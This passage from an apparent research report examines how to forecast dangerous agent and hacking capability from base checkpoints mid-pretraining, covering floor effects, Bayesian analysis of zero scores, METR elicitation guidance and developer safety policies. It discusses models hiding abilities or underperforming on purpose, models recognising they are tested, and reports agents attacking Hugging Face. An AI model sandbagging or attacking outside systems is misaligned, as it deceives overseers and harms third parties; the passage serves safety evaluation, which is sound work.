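Their own probes support the part about coding ability. When the checkpoints continued recorded SWE-bench Verified solutions from just before the fix, with 32 tries each, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron Ultra all beat Qwen by at least 16 points. Yet all three scored zero when they started from the task statement, so skill at writing patches cannot explain why Qwen did better from that starting point. It may explain some of Qwen's lead over Nemotron Nano and Super, which did worse than Qwen on the same probe and after identical fine-tuning.

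ASAP provides circumstantial evidence that exposure to agent data made the difference. These four models are of similar size, and each ran in the same SWE-agent version of ASAP:

| Model | Agent data in pretraining | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not known | 7.4 |
| Qin and colleagues' model, end of stage 2 | No | 10.2 |
| Qin and colleagues' model, end of stage 5 | Yes | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | not known | 34.2 |

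Qwen3.5 scores about as well as the model trained on trajectories, and its predecessor scores about as well as the model trained without them. This does not prove that Alibaba added agent data between the two Qwen generations, which probably differ in many other ways.

Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation either. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen models on the same 70,000 examples, the gap between them shrank from 27 points to 18. If Qwen3.5's advantage came only from familiarity with agent work, the shared training should have closed more of the gap. So some of the advantage seems to be lasting ability, which may itself have come from better data.

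The term "agent-formatted" may also overemphasize format. In ASAP, Qwen3.5 solved hardly any tasks when it had to write its actions in JSON. Qin and colleagues' model already wrote valid calls before it saw any trajectories. In stage 3, it got better at the work itself, including editing files, running tests and avoiding loops. Qwen's advantage may be of the same kind.

A direct test would be to run Qin and colleagues' checkpoints from the ends of stages 2 and 3 with only the task statement, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen. If the stage 2 checkpoint scored zero and the stage 3 checkpoint scored well above zero, the case that exposure to agent data raises the base score would be much stronger.

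### Comparing checkpoints across a change of data

A multiplier measured on a base model with agent data does not work for one without it. The 72B *daVinci-Dev* model trained on trajectories and Python pull requests rose from 54.8% to 57.8% with fine-tuning, a factor of 1.05. Applying that factor to Qin and colleagues' stage 2 checkpoint would predict 10.7%. Their model reached 27.3% by the end of the next stage, before any post-training, so the prediction would have been far too low.

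In the other direction, multiplying the 72B model's 54.8% by Qwen's factor of 3.4, which was measured from Qwen's cold-start score, would give more than 180%. Even adding the log-odds shift of 2.1 from the GPT-4 experiment would give about 91%.

Trends across checkpoints can mislead in the same way. Qin and colleagues' model gained less than a point in the last third of stage 2, then 17 points in stage 3. An evaluator extending the late stage 2 trend would have expected little change, and an observer who did not know the data had changed might have taken the jump for an ability emerging suddenly with more training.

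Conventional tests do not reliably reveal a change like this. After mid-training on trajectories and Python pull requests, the 32B *daVinci-Dev* model's score on HumanEval rose from 58% to 81%, while its score on the science questions of GPQA rose by less than a point. Singhal and colleagues found that Lightning's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 61.7% after 100 billion tokens of mid-training at the highest learning rate they tried. On its own, that drop would suggest that the model was getting worse.

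To compare the base scores of two checkpoints fairly, an evaluator needs the developer's record of when agent trajectories entered the training data, how many tokens they made up, which harnesses they came from and how long the training texts were. If any of these changed between the checkpoints, it is safer to give both the same light fine-tuning before comparing them.

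## What a near-zero score tells a safety evaluator

Suppose a developer is partway through a pretraining run and wants to know whether the finished model will be able to break into computer systems. The developer runs the latest base checkpoint on a set of agent tasks, and the checkpoint solves none of them. The published pairs of base and post-trained scores are for bug fixing rather than hacking, so this section uses SWE-bench Verified as a proxy for hacking tasks.

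### How far one zero should move a belief

Call a checkpoint strong if its post-trained version will solve at least 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and weak otherwise. The threshold is the lowest post-trained score among the six models that Yu and colleagues ran from the task statement. If the evaluator starts at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a zero:

P(strong | zero) = P(zero | strong) × P(strong) ÷ [P(zero | strong) × P(strong) + P(zero | weak) × P(weak)]

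All six checkpoints were strong and five of them scored zero, so P(zero | strong) is about 5/6. If a weak checkpoint always scores zero, an evaluator who initially gave a checkpoint a 50% chance of being strong would lower that to 0.417 ÷ (0.417 + 0.5), or about 45%, after seeing a zero. An evaluator who started at 80% would end at 77%.

The assumption about weak checkpoints makes the test look more informative, and nobody has checked it, because Yu and colleagues ran no weak checkpoints. If a fifth of weak checkpoints scored above zero, perhaps because their pretraining data included agent recordings, a zero would raise the 50% belief only to 51%.

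Repeating the test during the run doesn't help much. Ten independent zeros would lower the belief to 14%, but ten checkpoints from one run in one harness are far from independent. If the first checkpoint can't write a readable tool call, the other nine may fail for the same reason.

A zero should be stronger evidence of weakness in ASAP, the adapted harness in which none of the six base models that Qin and colleagues tested scored zero. Six models are too few to show that a strong model never scores zero, so a single zero doesn't prove that a model is weak. A standard correction adds one imaginary zero and one imaginary non-zero score to the data, which puts the chance that a strong model scores zero at 1/8. The sample may be smaller than six, because the two studies list post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores for only three of the models. The table starts from a 50% belief that the model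 is weak and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Evidence | Chance that a strong model scores zero | Belief after one zero |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's runs, five zeros in six | 83% (36 to 99.6%) | 45% (26 to 50%) |
| ASAP, no zeros in six | 12.5% (0 to 46%) | 11% (0 to 31%) |
| ASAP, no zeros in the three known to be strong | 20% (0 to 71%) | 17% (0 to 41%) |

The ASAP rows also depend on which models the team chose. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only checkpoint that both teams ran from the start of a task, and it scored above zero in both studies. If the five checkpoints that scored zero for NVIDIA also scored zero in ASAP, most of the contrast would disappear.

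Whether 11% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. The developer should then take precautions whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the odds were even before the test, a zero can bring the probability below that threshold only if strong models score zero less than 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an evaluator would have to see 59 strong models in a row score above zero.

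### Why a success is stronger evidence than a zero

Suppose that one weak checkpoint in a hundred solves at least one task in NVIDIA's set-up through luck or recall. A score above zero would then raise the same evaluator's belief from 50% to 94%, while a zero would lower it to 46%.

A model can't produce a working solution without the ability, but one weak link in the model, the prompt, the tool format or the server is enough to make it fail. A zero therefore only limits what the model can do in that harness, and the same model might score higher in another. A success is evidence about the model itself, even in an unusual harness like ASAP, because someone who stole the model's parameters could write the same harness.

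Successes need checking too, because the model may have memorised the solution or been given the hard part in a reference prefix. METR advises evaluators to look for long verbatim quotations from published solutions, and for code that works at the first attempt on a task that should take several rounds of debugging. It recommends collecting specific evidence of memorisation before throwing out a high score.

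An attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so for some dangerous tasks pass@8 is a better guide to risk than pass@1.

### METR's guidance

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for obtaining a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. It gave several reasons not to test the model exactly as it stands: someone may fine-tune a stolen copy, users will try many prompts, and a developer may have tweaked the model to fail the particular test. For a checkpoint in the middle of a training run, a more certain reason is that the developer plans to post-train it.

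The process begins with what METR calls basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least for instruction following, tool use and general agency, and gives it the best available harness. If there are several versions of the model or harness, the highest-scoring one counts. METR also says that, at a minimum, the model should not be noticeably worse at basic agent skills than earlier generations of models. A base checkpoint that can't format a tool call doesn't meet this standard, so its zero is a reason to do more elicitation.

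The evaluator then reads the failed attempts and sorts them into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a harness bug, a refusal, or a model ignoring a simple format, have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. An attentive non-expert should be able to spot them. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Tradeoffs fall in between and come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens.

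Evaluators improve the model and harness on one set of tasks, then test on another. They count real failures in the final test as failures, but if a failure is spurious, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, repair the attempt and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success.

If an evaluator treated every empty patch in ASAP's 100-task sample as a spurious failure and scored it as a success, MiMo-V2.5-Base would rise from 42% to 76% and base Qwen3.5-35B from 33% to 57%. The post-trained versions scored 74.0% and 49.4% across all 500 tasks in the ordinary SWE-agent harness, so the adjusted scores would have slightly overestimated their performance, which is the cautious direction for a safety evaluation.

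That agreement is partly luck. Many of the empty patches must come from tasks that the model couldn't have solved, and the public score for post-trained Qwen is 69.2%, well above 57%. The categories are also hard to apply. METR lists repetitive behaviour as spurious but persisting too long with an unpromising approach as a tradeoff, so MiMo's long, repetitive searches could be either.

The same exercise shows how little we can learn from NVIDIA's five zeros. Yu and colleagues don't publish the reasons for the failures, so under METR's rule the adjusted score could range from zero, if none of the failures were spurious, to 100%, if all of them were.

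METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. Later, another team should try to beat the score, and someone should compare the projection with what the model actually did.

A modest margin only makes sense if the evaluator measures the model after competent fine-tuning. ARC Evals (now METR) found that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to GPT-4's score, while ARC Evals's own later work on the agent added eight. Adding eight points to the base model's 5% would have fallen far short of the 30% that the post-trained model reached. Even a 26-point margin would have been too small for all five of NVIDIA's zeros, by 13 to 55 points.

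METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not used them in a full evaluation. In 2026, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two zero-scoring checkpoints in the same way, and both then scored far above zero, which supports METR's advice to fine-tune first. ASAP, also published in 2026, qualifies another recommendation by showing that an evaluator can sometimes get a usable score without fine-tuning, at least for checkpoints like those Qin and colleagues chose.

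### Whether to test base models at all

Safety researchers disagree about whether evaluators should run dangerous-capability tests on base models. Those in favour worry that post-training can teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. They compare this to a chess program rewarded for hard-fought games and punished for winning, which would learn to lose and get a low rating, although it might be playing very well. Testing the base model before post-training looks like a precaution that takes little effort.

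Opponents reply that post-training usually raises a model's ability at software and agent work, because developers want their models to be good at it. The opponents accept that a post-trained model might refuse tasks involving weapons or cybercrime, or not try hard, but they expect a small amount of fine-tuning to remove that behavior. Base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompting. The opponents would rather test a "helpful-only" model, which developers post-train to do whatever it is asked as well as it can, with no safety restrictions.

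Some supporters of testing base models agree that a helpful-only model would score higher, but are uneasy about creating one. Others think evaluators have used the wrong format. Chess games on the web are mostly lists of moves in a standard notation, so a base model will probably play better when continuing such a list than when asked for a move in conversation.

ASAP's results support this point about format, because Qwen scored far higher with a text log than with JSON. But they also support the opponents' main claim, because even with the better format and a worked prefix, the two base models that Qin and colleagues compared with their post-trained versions scored 15 and 36 points lower. At least in software, post-training doesn't seem to be hiding much capability.

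A base model's score can help expose hidden ability if it is above the floor. If a base checkpoint solved 15% of a set of hacking tasks and the finished model solved 3%, an evaluator would naturally suspect refusal or deliberate underperformance. If the base checkpoint scored zero, the comparison would give no sign of hidden ability, even if the finished model had some.

Partway through pretraining, the evaluator has no finished model to test in either form. The closest substitute for a helpful-only model is a copy of the checkpoint that the evaluator has lightly fine-tuned on agent tasks but not trained to refuse.

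### What developers' policies cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies that AI companies have published. These policies typically call for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. Sample policy text on METR's site contains a similar commitment and a promise to put strong safety and security measures in place before a model develops hazardous abilities. A company can keep that promise only if it can anticipate those abilities, and for a model still in pretraining that means forecasting from a base checkpoint.

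A testing schedule does not specify which version of the model to test. A company could comply fully by running each base checkpoint in a harness built for chat models and recording a series of zeros.

OpenAI has published the most detail on the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

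OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI suggests that developers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would block further progress. It also recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the company's own sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses. The floor effect is a smaller problem during reinforcement learning than for base checkpoints, which come earlier, because a model in reinforcement learning can normally operate a harness already.

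Other OpenAI documents also focus on later stages. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI said at the time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

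In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It wanted to study the model's behaviour and test safeguards before committing to the large run. Light fine-tuning of a base checkpoint takes the same approach on a smaller scale.

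Help Net Security also describes a monitoring rule that applies to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models "of Sol capability or higher", meaning OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers need a sound estimate of a new model's ability to apply such a rule. If a developer judged a new checkpoint by its raw agent score, a model that would soon overtake Sol could look far too weak for the rule to apply.

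### A procedure for testing one checkpoint

The evaluator should first confirm that the zero is real by counting empty or unreadable outputs and running a control that should succeed. A base checkpoint with a known score is a better control than a post-trained model, which may use a different text format and so miss a fault in the setup used for the base model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base would be suitable, since it has scored well above zero in two laboratories.

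The task environments need the same check. Yu and colleagues reset each code repository between attempts but deliberately kept files that the version-control system ignores, because some of these are compiled components the software needs to run. Deleting them would have made correct patches fail. These checks take little work compared with the rest of the procedure, but they find only the faults someone thought to look for.

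The next step is to adapt the harness to the checkpoint by using a plain-text log, trying several formats, and running tasks with and without a worked prefix. This requires no training, but it can use many tokens. At ASAP's limits of 30 steps and 2,048 tokens a step, eight attempts at each of 500 tasks could generate up to 246 million tokens, in addition to those the model reads as the logs grow. A first pass over 100 tasks with three attempts each would generate at most about 18 million.

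The prefix is the weak point, particularly for dangerous tasks. A strong model may refuse to write the opening steps of a cyberattack, and if it does write them, those steps may include the hard part of the task. A prefix from an unrelated task might avoid both problems.

The evaluator can next use probes whose scores don't bunch at the floor. One probe measures the probability the checkpoint assigns to the decisive step of a recorded solution, and another has the checkpoint continue from just before that step. The evaluator needs to prepare the recordings only once, and the likelihood probe then takes little enough compute to repeat throughout a training run. Continuations take far more. In one measurement by Yu and colleagues, replaying the recorded steps took up 48% of the running time. Saving the state of each environment removed nearly all of that time but required about 64 gigabytes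 of storage for 120 starting points.

Partial credit is another way to avoid the floor effect. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks, all of which had scored zero under the usual rule. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour, and 84% of the attempts broke nothing that had worked before. The model was a "base" only in that it had not yet been through that study's reinforcement learning. It typically worked for about 150 steps, so it was already a capable agent. A pretrained checkpoint that never edits a file would score zero even with partial credit.

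These probes all need something to measure against, and there are no successful recordings to cut up for an ability that no existing model has. Human experts could write solutions, but the evidence that the probes work comes from actions by AI agents, particularly on coding tasks. The probes also give a ranking, so the evaluator needs earlier models with known outcomes to turn the result into a forecast.

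The fourth step is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint lightly on agent work, without training it to refuse, and run the benchmark normally. The published recipes range from 70,000 examples to 16.8 billion tokens. This step is the most expensive and the most likely to change the evaluator's mind, as it did for Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super. The developer should also put one or two older checkpoints through the same recipe and compare the results with those models' final scores, to see how much full post-training added beyond the light fine-tuning.

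The fine-tuned copy may be more dangerous than the checkpoint it came from. OpenAI restructured its research systems after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. The copy needs the same isolation, even if the original scored zero on everything. Light fine-tuning can also give a misleading result. The model may learn the ability from the fine-tuning data rather than already having it, which is the safer error, or the recipe may be too weak to bring out abilities that full post-training will.

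Finally, the evaluator should report a range and state its conditions. The bottom of the range is the best score any version of the checkpoint has reached. The top adds a margin for the rest of post-training, based on earlier models. The three checkpoints that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way finished below their public post-trained scores by 7.4 points (Nemotron Super), 8.0 points (Qwen) and 10.3 points (Nano). Predicting each model's final score from the other two gaps gives a range that contains the actual score for Qwen, starts less than a point too high for Nemotron Super, and ends more than two points too low for Nano.

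Two earlier models are evidently too few to set the width of the forecast range. With all three, a standard 95% range for a fourth model runs from about 1 to 16 points above its fine-tuned score. A new checkpoint that scored 53% after the same fine-tuning would have a forecast of roughly 54% to 69%, even if it had scored zero as a base model.

The range takes no extra work once the other steps are complete. However, it is based on the assumption that the new model will get about as much post-training as the earlier ones, in similar subjects. A developer that plans to do far more reinforcement learning on computer security than before should raise the top of the range, and the developer will know this before pretraining ends.
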